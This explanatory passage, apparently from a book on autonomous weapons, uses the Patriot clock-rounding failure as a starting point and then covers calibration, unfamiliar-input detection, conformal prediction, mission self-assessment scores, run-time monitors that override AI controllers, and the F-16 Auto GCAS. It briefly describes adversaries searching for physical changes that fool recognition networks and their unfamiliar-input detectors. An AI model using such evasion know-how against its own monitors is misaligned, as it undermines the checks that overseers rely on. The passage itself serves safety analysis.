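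Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) to find out whether software was to blame. Its investigators examined the programs down to individual machine instructions and interviewed the officials who maintained them. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that the radar first searched a whole beam of sky. Once the radar had found an object that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would appear next and examined only that part of the beam, called the range gate. The computer confirmed the object as a Scud if it appeared inside the gate and ignored anything outside.

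This resembles the test on a satellite fix, where the software also discards measurements too far from its prediction. At Dhahran, a wrong prediction excluded a measurement that would have been right.

The error arose when the computer converted its clock's count to seconds. The clock counted whole tenths of a second, so after an hour it read 36,000. The computer multiplied the count by 0.1, which has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. The binary digits of 0.1 begin 0.0001100110011 and repeat forever, so a computer has to cut them off. The computer scientist Skeel calculated in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the first 23 digits after the point give 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is slightly too small.

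The missing amount is 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.0000000954 seconds per tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, so the total error is 0.3433 seconds, as GAO printed. The same calculation reproduces GAO's other figures.

| Hours running | Ticks of the clock | Calculated error (seconds) | Error in GAO's report (seconds) | Shift of range gate in GAO's report (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
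| 1 | 36,000 | 0.00343 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.02747 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.06866 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.34332 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances are less consistent. A shift of 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but GAO elsewhere gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 metres per second). At that speed the shift would be 575 metres. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion. Army officials said the system couldn't track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half or more, which happened after about 20 hours, and the battery had been running for five times as long.

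Skeel noticed that the clock's inaccuracy alone can't explain a shift of more than half a kilometre. To predict a missile's movement, the computer uses the time between two radar pulses, which it calculates by subtracting one pulse's time from the other's. If both times are too small by the same proportion, the subtraction removes almost all of the error. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error would move the gate by less than 2 millimetres.

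According to Skeel, an earlier improvement had made the prediction worse. Programmers modifying the software to cope with fast ballistic missiles had added a more accurate way of converting the time, but not in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled and the whole 0.3433 seconds entered the prediction. Skeel cites "further inquiries" without naming his informants, and GAO doesn't mention the mismatch. But the arithmetic works only if there was some such mismatch.

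### Two weeks' warning

The Army had evidence of the problem before the attack. Israeli forces also operated Patriots and had attached data recorders to them. On 11 February the Army office responsible for the system received their data, which showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so the Army could have calculated that it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials did not do this. They assumed that other users ran their systems for less than eight hours at a time.

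They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but didn't specify how long. The battery at Dhahran could have remedied the problem at any time by switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The new software arrived on 26 February, the day after the attack.

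American commanders also had recorders but decided not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. The Patriot had no recorder of its own, so it kept no history that could have shown its users the gate drifting day by day.

A correct clock would not have guaranteed an interception. In April 1992, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two principal documents did not support the project manager's claim that Patriots had succeeded against 70 per cent of Scuds. The error removed whatever chance the battery had. (The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 made a different mistake, by classifying a friendly aircraft as a missile.)

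A built-in hardware test would have found nothing wrong at Dhahran. The clock counted correctly, the memory held the digits programmers had stored, and the processor multiplied them as instructed. GAO mentions no alarm from the battery. Even a check that repeated the calculation would have passed if it used the same shortened value of 0.1. A check could have exposed the error only by using a more precise value or an outside comparison, such as the one the Israeli recorders made possible.

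A much simpler safeguard would also have worked. Engineers had designed the Patriot to fight aircraft at up to twice the speed of sound and to stay in one place for only a few hours. At Dhahran it was operating outside both limits, and it could have detected the second because its clock recorded how long it had been running. Software could have compared that time with a stored limit of, say, eight hours and prompted the crew to restart the system. Nobody had set such a limit, because nobody had expected the system to run for so long. After the war, the Army tested the Patriot's endurance to check whether long running times caused other problems.

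## How can a weapon tell that it is beyond its competence?

The Patriot at Dhahran already counted the hours it had been running, so it needed only a limit to compare them with. Competence is harder to check, because no instrument on board measures how well a weapon recognises tanks, so the weapon has to estimate this. It can estimate its competence on one object at a time, using the numbers its recognition software produces while identifying the object. It can also estimate its competence for a whole mission, by simulating the mission many times and counting how often it succeeds.

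### What a confidence score measures

Most recognition software is now a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes until the program labels a collection of example pictures correctly. For each new picture, the network computes a raw score for every label it has learned. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into confidence scores that add up to 100 per cent:

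confidence in a label = e^(raw score of that label) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) over all labels

Suppose the tank munition's network has three labels, and an object scores 6 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for bus. Softmax converts these scores into 97.6 per cent confidence in "tank". A combine harvester has no label and only faintly resembles anything that does, so its scores might be 1, −3 and −4. Softmax again gives 97.6 per cent for "tank", because all three scores have dropped by five and it depends only on the differences between them.

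*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) describes softmax confidence as a relative score. It shows which known label fits best, but not whether any label fits well enough. In a test on photographs of birds, a classifier accepted 16 per cent of the unfamiliar birds as known species. The share rose to 44 per cent among unfamiliar birds classified with a confidence of at least 0.9. Look-alikes cause the most trouble, and armies create them deliberately when they use inflatable tanks as decoys.

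Training also pushes the network's confidence up. As Pourkamali-Anaraki explains in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025), training minimises a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct label. Raising that confidence from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010, so training can keep raising the network's confidence in answers that are already correct. The penalty does not measure whether the same confidence would be justified on new pictures.

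### Calibration

A confidence score works as a probability only if it is calibrated, which means that of all answers given at 90 per cent confidence, 90 per cent are right. To check this, testers run the software on objects whose identity they know, group the detections by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with the share that was right. If a test produces 200 detections at 95 per cent confidence and only 160 of them, or 80 per cent, are right, the software is overconfident by 15 points.

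The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages these gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = Σ (detections in the group ÷ all detections) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose the same test also produced 300 detections at 70 per cent confidence, of which 216, or 72 per cent, were right. The calibration error is then 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.02, or 0.072. Someone who saw only that figure would miss the 15-point gap among the most confident detections, which are the ones a weapon acts on. A low calibration error also doesn't make the scores useful. Software that assigns 80 per cent confidence to everything and is right four times in five has an error of zero, but its scores can't separate right identifications from wrong ones.

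According to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), calibration got worse as networks made fewer mistakes. The paper's favoured remedy, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by a single number, the temperature. Engineers choose it using labelled pictures kept out of training. With a temperature of 2, raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 become 3, 1 and 0.5, and confidence in "tank" falls from 97.6 to 82.1 per cent. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that accuracy does not change, because the labels stay in the same order. The network's confidence that the combine harvester is a tank also falls to 82.1 per cent, so scaling does not help it tell the two apart.

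A temperature also suits only the conditions in which engineers chose it. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested corrections of this kind on software that detects objects in road scenes. When the sensor data was corrupted, calibration fell to about the level of uncorrected software. Corrections that accounted for how much earlier data was similar to each input did consistently better.

Testers of aerial detection software must first decide what counts as a correct detection. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) studied infrared drone images in which each person fills less than 0.1 per cent of the picture. Detection software draws a box around each object, and the usual rule accepts the box if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. For a person 4 pixels wide and 12 high, a box that is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically scores 22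 ÷ 74, or 0.30. The rule rejects this box, although it partly covers the person. When Zhang and Su used the rule in a training method meant to improve calibration, the calibration error rose in all three groups of images. In the group where people stood out least from the background, it rose from 0.0689 to 0.0761. When they scored boxes by distance instead, the error on that measure fell, and a separate check on the boxes' centres gave the same result.

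Confidence scores also cover only the objects that the software reports. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that detectors give no explicit estimate of uncertainty for the rest of the picture. If the munition's software overlooks the bus beside the tank, it will give the bus no score at all, even if its scores for the tank are perfectly calibrated. Testers can at least look for parts of the picture where the software does poorly. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes earlier work that grouped detections by size and position in the picture as well as by confidence. Grouping by position would separate the damaged third of the tank munition's image from the rest.

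### Unfamiliar inputs

Another approach measures how much a picture differs from the training pictures, whatever label the network gives it. The simplest methods use the size of the highest raw score, which softmax discards. The harvester's highest score is 1 and the tank's is 6, so a minimum of 3 would flag the harvester as unfamiliar. Other methods measure how far the picture's features are from those of the training pictures. Features are the long list of numbers that the network computes from a picture just before it computes the raw scores.

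Researchers often grade such detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested detectors of unfamiliar images on civilian aerial scenes. They trained networks on one collection of images and tested them on separately gathered collections, using only the kinds of scene that the collections shared. One network's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 84.4 per cent. Six detection methods that judged one image at a time had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. At a threshold that classified 95 per cent of one kind of image (familiar or unfamiliar) correctly, these methods misclassified 83 to 88 per cent of the other kind. A munition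 using such a detector at that threshold would either miss most unfamiliar images or flag most familiar ones as unfamiliar.

Tests that compared a batch of 16, 32 or 64 pictures with the training collection did better, and mostly improved with larger batches. One of them reliably detected the change with only 16 pictures. But a batch takes time to collect, and Almansour and Tonguz left that time out of their measurements. A batch test also can't assess a particular object, such as one decoy in a familiar field. It could detect that the landscape below is unlike the munition's training footage, perhaps because of snow, before the munition has found anything to attack.

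These detectors are also limited because a network can label an unfamiliar picture correctly. The network in this test did so for 84 per cent of the pictures from the new collection, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would have raised an alarm over many correct answers.

Military researchers call unfamiliar objects in radar images "confusers". In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025), Flynn and two researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory, Ebersole and Zelnio, trained networks to recognise ten types of target and reject everything else. Real radar images are expensive, so most of the training images were simulated, with up to 250 real ones added. The training data also included three other types of object, labelled only as non-targets, and the test included types that were not in the training data.

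With 250 measured images, one network separated targets from confusers with an AUROC of 0.91, and 25 networks together reached 0.95. When the test contained only targets, the 25 networks named 92 per cent of them correctly. But once they also had to reject confusers, using a fixed threshold, their accuracy over all objects was 74 per cent despite the AUROC of 0.95, largely because they mistook many confusers for two of the target types.

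When trained without any measured images, 25 networks did worse than one. AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.80, and accuracy on targets fell from 43 to 35 per cent. Agreement among networks is weak evidence if they all learned from the same flawed simulation.

### When the background does the work

A network may also learn from the wrong part of the picture. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in two simple scenes. The network recognised 96.8 per cent of vehicles in other images from those scenes, but only 22.8 per cent in three new, more cluttered ones. In a further experiment, with training and test images from the same set of scenes, Shaya blanked out a square around each vehicle. The network still identified the missing vehicle 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing,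 because it had learned which vehicles stood on which ground. When Shaya instead blanked out the background in the new scenes, accuracy there rose from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent.

Shaya measured accuracy rather than confidence, so the network's confidence may also have fallen in the new scenes. But calibrating the network on spare images from the training scenes would have been dangerous, because a confidence of about 97 per cent would have been correct for those scenes but badly wrong everywhere else.

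One of Shaya's results suggests a simple check. Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the radar's downward viewing angle and the nearest angle in the training images. It averaged 57 per cent at a gap of 15 degrees, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. A weapon can work out its viewing angle from its height and the direction of its sensor. Its software could then compare that angle with a stored list of training angles, much as the Patriot could have checked its running time, without examining the network.

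However, adding images can make such a list misleading. When most vehicle types had training images at the current angle and a few didn't, the network recognised those few only 9.0 per cent of the time at a gap of 45 degrees, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had images at that angle. It mistook most images of the missing types for types it had seen from that angle. The software would therefore need a list of training angles for each vehicle type, and even that wouldn't cover a vehicle that nobody had included.

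### Declining to answer

Software with a confidence score can abstain, or decline to classify an object, when the score is too low. It then makes fewer mistakes but classifies fewer objects. Coverage is the share of objects it classifies. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025) measures this trade-off by sorting pictures from least to most uncertain, adding them one at a time, and calculating accuracy at each level of coverage.

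For example, a program that labels all of 1,000 objects might get 100 wrong. With a moderate threshold it labels 700 and gets 28 wrong, or 4 per cent. With a strict one it labels 400 and gets 8 wrong, or 2 per cent. The strict threshold avoids 92 errors, but the program also withholds 508 answers that would have been right. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a tank compared with destroying a bus, which the software cannot determine.

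Abstention also depends on how good the confidence scores are. It removes low-confidence errors first, so a decoy that the weapon identifies as a target with 97 per cent confidence will pass almost any threshold. Raising the threshold may even increase the proportion of such look-alikes among the remaining errors.

### A guarantee with a condition

Conformal prediction produces a set of labels instead of one, with a guarantee of how often the set contains the right label. Engineers choose a tolerable error rate, α, and collect *n* labelled objects that they didn't use in training. For each object they calculate an oddness score. In the simplest version, this is 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct label. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position *k* as a threshold:

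*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 objects and an α of 10 per cent, *k* is 90. If the 90th score is 0.85, the set for a new object includes every label with a confidence of at least 15 per cent. An object with confidences of 60 per cent for tank, 30 for truck and 10 for bus gets the set "tank or truck". A cautiously designed munition might attack only when the set contains "tank" and nothing else.

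The set will contain the right label at least 90 per cent of the time if the new object is no different in kind from the other 99. When all 100 oddness scores are ranked, the new object's score is then equally likely to take any place, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. The network doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, but a poor network produces larger sets. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same reasoning to decide when to alert a flight-test crew, with a miss rate that the user chooses.

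The condition that the new object is no different in kind from the calibration examples is called exchangeability. A munition calibrated on summer footage doesn't meet it in winter. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee held for test images like those used in calibration, but failed when the kind of image changed, or even just the mix of labels. The paper suggests collecting a new calibration set for each setting, which is easier for a hospital than for an army in enemy territory.

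Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recalibrate on the network's own guesses instead of new labels. In tests on standard collections of small images, this recovered some of the lost coverage but made the prediction sets larger. Their mathematical bounds assume a limit on how far conditions have changed, and for a munition over unfamiliar ground, the size of that change is unknown.

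The method has had some success on aerial images. Pourkamali-Anaraki applied it to single frames from drone videos of seven kinds of event, including floods, fires and traffic collisions, and obtained useful sets from few labelled examples. Temperature scaling didn't consistently make the sets smaller. All the frames came from one collection of YouTube clips, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work if a drone moved to a new setting.

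Even where the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all objects. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it doesn't extend to every subgroup, and for a weapon the subgroup that matters is the objects it would attack. Among 1,000 objects, 900 might get sets of two labels that always include the right one, while the other 100 are all trucks but get the set "tank". The sets would include the right label 90 per cent of the time, as guaranteed, but a weapon that attacks only when "tank" is the sole label would attack only trucks.

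An enemy can break the condition deliberately, because he chooses what the weapon sees. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates physical attacks, designed to work from different viewing angles, on radar recognition networks that scored between 98.8 and 99.7 per cent on ordinary test images. Such scores don't measure resistance to deception, because nobody was trying to deceive the networks in the test. An attacker with a copy of the network can try changes to a vehicle's appearance until the network mislabels it, and can keep searching for a change that makes it do so with high confidence. A separate detector of unfamiliar inputs makes the search harder, but an attacker who also has a copy of the detector can search for a change that gets past both.

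### Why the error rate is not enough

Suppose engineers overcome all these difficulties and know the munition's error rates exactly. It detects 95 per cent of tanks and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of other objects. If one object in every 100 is a tank, then 10,000 objects include 100 tanks and 9,900 other things. The munition detects 95 of the tanks and raises false alarms on 198 of the other objects. Only 95 of its 293 alarms, about 32 per cent, are correct.

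As with the built-in tests that mostly raised false alarms, the cause is the rarity of the thing sought. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the share of objects that are tanks, then

share of alarms that are right = *d* × *p* ÷ (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

The same munition is right in 98 per cent of its alarms on a test range where half the objects are tanks, but in under 5 per cent where one object in 1,000 is a tank. The trial result, in which 95 of every 100 objects that the munition labelled as tanks really were tanks, therefore depends partly on how many tanks the testers put on the range. Calibration depends on this too, so confidence scores that were correct on the range will be far too high over farmland full of tractors, even if the camera works perfectly and the tractors look just like those in the test.

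For 95 per cent of its alarms to be right when one object in 100 is a tank, the munition would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. A second look would also make its alarms more reliable. If the errors on the two looks were independent, two alarms on the same object would be right about 96 per cent of the time. The second look adds much less than this, because a tractor that resembles a tank in one frame will probably resemble one in the next. A look from another direction or with another type of sensor would add more.

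No sensor on the munition measures *p*, so people have to supply it. They may know from other intelligence that an armoured column entered the valley that morning. If the column leaves at 13:00 and nobody updates *p*, the munition still recognises targets as well as before, but its alarms are much less likely to be right.

### Rehearsing the mission

A munition can recognise tanks well and still fail, for instance because a headwind drains its battery before it reaches them. Software can estimate the munition's competence at a whole mission by simulating the plan many times, with random variation in factors such as gusts and starting conditions, and counting how often the result is good enough.

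*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) sets out a framework for such self-assessment with five parts. They cover the likely outcomes, the quality of the planning method, the quality of the machine's model of the world, alignment and past experience. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, developed the part about outcomes into a score called generalized outcome assessment, or GOA. The user picks an outcome, such as the number of sites an aircraft visits, and ranks its possible values from worst to best. The user also states the lowest acceptable rank, *r*. After the simulated runs, *P*(*z*) is the share of runs that ended at rank *z*. The software then calculates

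*U* = Σ (*z* − *r* + 1) × *P*(*z*), for all ranks from *r* upwards

*L* = Σ (*r* − *z*) × *P*(*z*), for all ranks below *r*

GOA = (*U* − *L*) ÷ (*U* + *L*)

*U* measures how often and how comfortably the runs met the standard, and *L* how often and how badly they missed it. GOA runs from −1, when every run failed, to +1, when every run succeeded. For example, suppose an aircraft must visit at least three sites. In 25 runs, it visits four sites 4 times, three sites 10 times, two sites 8 times and one site 3 times. *U* is (4 × 2 + 10 × 1) ÷ 25, or 0.72, and *L* is (8 × 1 + 3 × 2) ÷ 25, or 0.56. GOA is (0.72 − 0.56) ÷ (0.72 + 0.56), or 0.125, which the software shows the operator as "fair". Scores above 0.5 appear as "very good" and those below −0.5 as "very bad".

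The score depends on how far each run exceeds or misses the target, so it is not a probability of success. In the example, 56 per cent of runs succeeded. If the three worst runs had visited no site instead of one, 56 per cent would still have succeeded but the score would have dropped to 0.03. This sensitivity to the size of a failure is useful, but a large margin in some runs can also outweigh failure in others. Suppose an aircraft must land with at least 10 per cent of its battery, and it lands with 50 per cent in four runs out of five and runs flat in the fifth. *U* is 41 × 0.8, or 32.8, and *L* is 10 × 0.2, or 2. The score is 0.89, so the operator sees "very good", even though the aircraft loses power in one run out of five. Showing the operator the failure rate beside the label would be safer.

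### Calm air and wind

Conlon and colleagues tested the score on a simulated reconnaissance aircraft with a wingspan of 2.6 metres, similar to one that soldiers launch by hand. A neural network learned how the aircraft moves from 40,000 one-minute flights with random control inputs. Planning software used the network's predictions to choose the next action, replanning every second. The aircraft had 60 seconds to pass within 25 metres of as many of six sites as it could. The researchers ran the mission 25 times in still air and 25 times in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second.

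| Outcome | Still air, mean (standard deviation) | Wind, mean (standard deviation) | Standard required | Report in still air | Report in wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery left | 52% (23) | 27% (23) | At least 40% | Very good | Very bad |
| Time to first site | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) | Within 20 s | Very good | Very good |
| Sites visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) | At least 3 | Very good | Even chance |

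The score reflects variation between runs that an average leaves out. Runs reached an average of 3 sites without wind and 2.5 in wind, but in wind they reached anywhere from none to four, so the operator gets a report of an even chance of success instead of near certainty. When four sites were required, the report was "very bad" in both conditions.

The experiment shows that the score changes sensibly with the wind when the simulator contains the right wind. But the simulator also stood in for reality, so the results can't show how well the score would predict real flights. The score is also based on only 25 runs, which is a small number for a weapon. A plan that fails 11 per cent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all 25 runs and scoring a perfect +1.

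Computing time is a further obstacle. On a laptop, simulating the set of flights took 46.7 seconds on average, while calculating the score took 0.0005 seconds. If simulation time grows in proportion to mission length, assessing the tank munition's two-hour flight would take over an hour and a half. That might be acceptable before launch, but an assessment started at 13:20, with forty minutes of flight left, would take about 31 minutes, leaving nine minutes of flight. A faster computer would shorten the wait. Fewer runs or a simpler simulation would too, but they would also make the estimate less reliable.

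Software can avoid repeating the assessment without cause. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a simulated delivery robot that used a fast statistical test to compare its observations with its model's predictions during the task, and reassessed itself only when the two diverged. This is like comparing a satellite fix with a predicted position. A ground robot can stop while it recalculates, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying. Experiments with ground robots suggest that self-assessment reports help supervisors choose suitable tasks, but tests with real aircraft and human supervisors were still to come when the 2025 study appeared.

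### DARPA's programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, started a programme on this problem called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML). When it announced the programme in January 2019, DARPA said that autonomous systems couldn't tell people in real time when changes in weather or lighting affected their competence (DARPA, 2019). It wanted learning systems to keep track of what they had learned, under which conditions, and where their methods applied, so that operators could choose a suitable machine for a task and decide how much autonomy to give it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* describes a plan for three years of research and one year of demonstrations.

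BAE Systems, a defence company, developed a product called MindfuL with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*, the first release could detect, at a basic level, an environment that a system had not been trained for.

*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022), by two BAE employees, reports results from the programme's second year. They used a simulated self-driving car whose neural network judged the distance to obstacles. They generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. Separate software learned which conditions affected the network and used them to predict how well it would perform and which of several typical patterns of internal activity, or "strategies", it would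 show. An unexpected pattern could then serve as a warning, for example if one that normally appears only in sunshine appeared at night.

Planer and Sierchio report that the software identified over 95 per cent of the conditions that affected competence. It predicted the network's strategy correctly in 90 per cent of trials, and in 100 per cent when it could give a range of likely strategies, which is easier to get right. Its predictions of performance scored 80 per cent when it used a simple summary of conditions and 99 per cent when it used all the detail it had. These are a contractor's figures for its own product, and the paper doesn't give the number of trials behind them.

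The most useful measure for an operator would be reliability, or how often the car meets a requirement such as detecting 99 per cent of obstacles in time on a sunny day. Planer and Sierchio explain how their software would estimate reliability and would suggest an alternative when the network is likely to fail, but they give no results.

DARPA's *CAML* now describes the programme as complete and lists its aims but no results. DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), an earlier summary by the Pentagon's test office, gives no results either. DARPA also helped to pay for the study of the simulated aircraft, though the article doesn't name the programme. The published results therefore support only the claim that software in a simulated world can learn which conditions make a neural network less reliable. They don't show how the software performs in a condition that nobody simulated, which is the situation DARPA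 was worried about.

### The model behind the estimate

Every method described here compares the weapon's current situation with material that engineers prepared earlier. Calibration uses a set of test pictures, conformal prediction a list of oddness scores, and mission assessment a simulated world. If that material leaves out what has gone wrong, the estimate will not reflect it. For example, if the tank munition's real camera loses a third of its picture but the simulated camera still works, the simulated attacks will keep succeeding and the score will stay at "very good". Running 10,000 simulations instead of 25 would make the score more precise but would not correct this error.

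During a flight, software can detect some of these errors by comparing its predictions of position and battery use with the instruments' readings. It can't check target recognition this way, because once the munition has labeled an object as a tank, nothing on board can later establish whether it was one. If the munition attacks, it destroys itself before anyone can find out.

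## What does a weapon do with what it knows about itself?

By 13:20 the tank munition has logged a camera fault and two restarts. This record makes an attack safer only if the munition changes what it does in response. Engineers and commanders decide the possible changes before launch and write them into the software as rules, such as "if a quarter of the picture is missing, stop attacking and call the operator".

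### Seven responses

A weapon that detects a problem with itself can respond in roughly seven ways.

| Response | What the tank munition would do | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Search and attack as planned | Everything the attack depends on |
| Change sensor or plan | Fly lower, or use only the undamaged part of the picture | A sensor or route that the fault hasn't affected |
| Lower its own autonomy | Keep searching, but attack only with an operator's approval for the rest of the flight | The radio link, and an operator with time to answer |
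| Ask a person | Send a picture of one object with a fault report, and circle until an answer comes | The radio link, and enough battery to wait |
| Break off | Drop the current target and climb away | Enough height and speed to pull out of the dive |
| Return | Fly back and land | Navigation, battery and some means of landing |
| Make itself harmless | Disarm the warhead and come down in a chosen place | The disarming mechanism, and a safe place to fall |

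Some of these options expire. At 13:20 the munition has enough charge for 43 minutes. If its base is 30 minutes away, it has to turn back by 13:33. If it circles for 15 minutes waiting for an answer, it can no longer return, but it can still disarm itself, as some mines do after a set time.

A fault can also undermine the weapon's response to it. A munition that navigates home using a false satellite position will arrive somewhere else. The Defense Science Board lists fail-safe and return-to-base modes among the design features that an adversary might exploit. An enemy who learns that a munition returns home when it loses its link can make it turn back by jamming the link.

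### A monitor that can take over

The software that flies the munition and picks out targets may be too complex to test fully, so engineers can't be sure it will follow the rules. They can add a run-time monitor, a simpler and separately checked component that watches the software during operation and can override it.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a monitor checks each action proposed by a primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot. If the action would keep the system safe, it goes ahead unchanged. If not, a backup controller replaces it with a safe one. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup, so verification doesn't get harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and they needn't repeat it after every software update. Hobbs and colleagues add that people still need some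 confidence in the primary controller.

A monitor has to act before the system reaches a limit. Take a car heading for a wall. The highest speed from which it can still stop is

safe speed = √(2 × braking deceleration × distance to the wall)

If the car is 20 metres from a wall and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, its maximum safe speed is 17.9 metres per second, or 64 kilometres an hour. At 70 kilometres an hour, it hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid the crash. A monitor therefore has to check whether braking would still work, because checking only whether the car had touched the wall would be useless.

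The backup must also leave the system in a state it can safely stay in. A ground vehicle can stop, and an aeroplane can fly in circles. The tank munition could circle inside its search area without attacking, but its battery will run out at about 14:03, so its designers have to plan what happens then.

### When the F-16 flies itself

F-16 fighters carry a monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It watches the pilot and takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and Li (2023) point out in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that it uses no machine learning.

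The computer repeatedly predicts the path that the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with stored terrain heights plus a safety margin. According to Airman's *Point Of Recovery*, the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing and the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity (5 g). It keeps pulling until the aircraft is certain to clear the ground, then hands back control. Fabara's *Demonstration of how the Auto GCAS works* says that the pilot can end the recovery at any time.

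The designers had to decide how late the system should act, measured as the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. Suppose an aircraft at a height of 400 metres is descending at 100 metres per second and would lose 250 metres in a recovery. It has 1.5 seconds left. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From this, the designers concluded that an automatic recovery started with less than 1.5 seconds left would come later than an alert pilot's own and so wouldn't be a nuisance.

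The designers of the collision avoidance system ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot predicted that a single unnecessary recovery would lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them unprotected. So the system doesn't activate during landing or refuelling, and pilots can choose smaller safety margins for low flying.

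Auto GCAS also stays inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed. If the navigation system gave a false reading of which way was up, an automatic recovery might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The monitor therefore needs self-knowledge too, so it checks that the other components are still sending signals and that their readings are plausible.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor radioed him to recover. At the third call, the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

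The system entered service in late 2014. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, and *Auto GCAS*, by its maker Lockheed Martin, gives the same count. An older count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory, which helped to develop the system, also says it can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths caused by pilots flying working aircraft into the ground. The pilots in the twelve aircraft would probably have died without the system, but twelve successes can't confirm the 98 per cent figure. A system that worked only 78 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. A count of rescues also leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent.

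### From aircraft to weapons

Auto GCAS works well because it can calculate a collision from things it measures, such as speed, height and position. A monitor on the tank munition could enforce the edge of the search area in the same way. If the munition needs 100 metres to turn around, the monitor has to start the turn at least 100 metres before the boundary, or 150 metres if the navigation system may be wrong by 50. The monitor could also enforce the 14:00 expiry time and a minimum battery charge. Enforcing "attack only tanks" would be harder, because the monitor would need its own way to recognise a tank, and a program that can do that is no longer simple. The monitor could at least block attacks when the camera has lost part of its picture.

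Designers would have to reverse some of the choices that suit a piloted aircraft. When Auto GCAS shuts itself off because of a fault, a pilot is usually still flying. If a munition's monitor shuts itself off, nothing restrains the software it was checking, so a failed monitor should block the attack. False alarms also matter differently. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should reopen whenever a passenger might be in the way, since an unnecessary reopening does little harm. A monitor that blocks attacks is more like the lift doors than like Auto GCAS if a wrong strike is much worse than a missed one.

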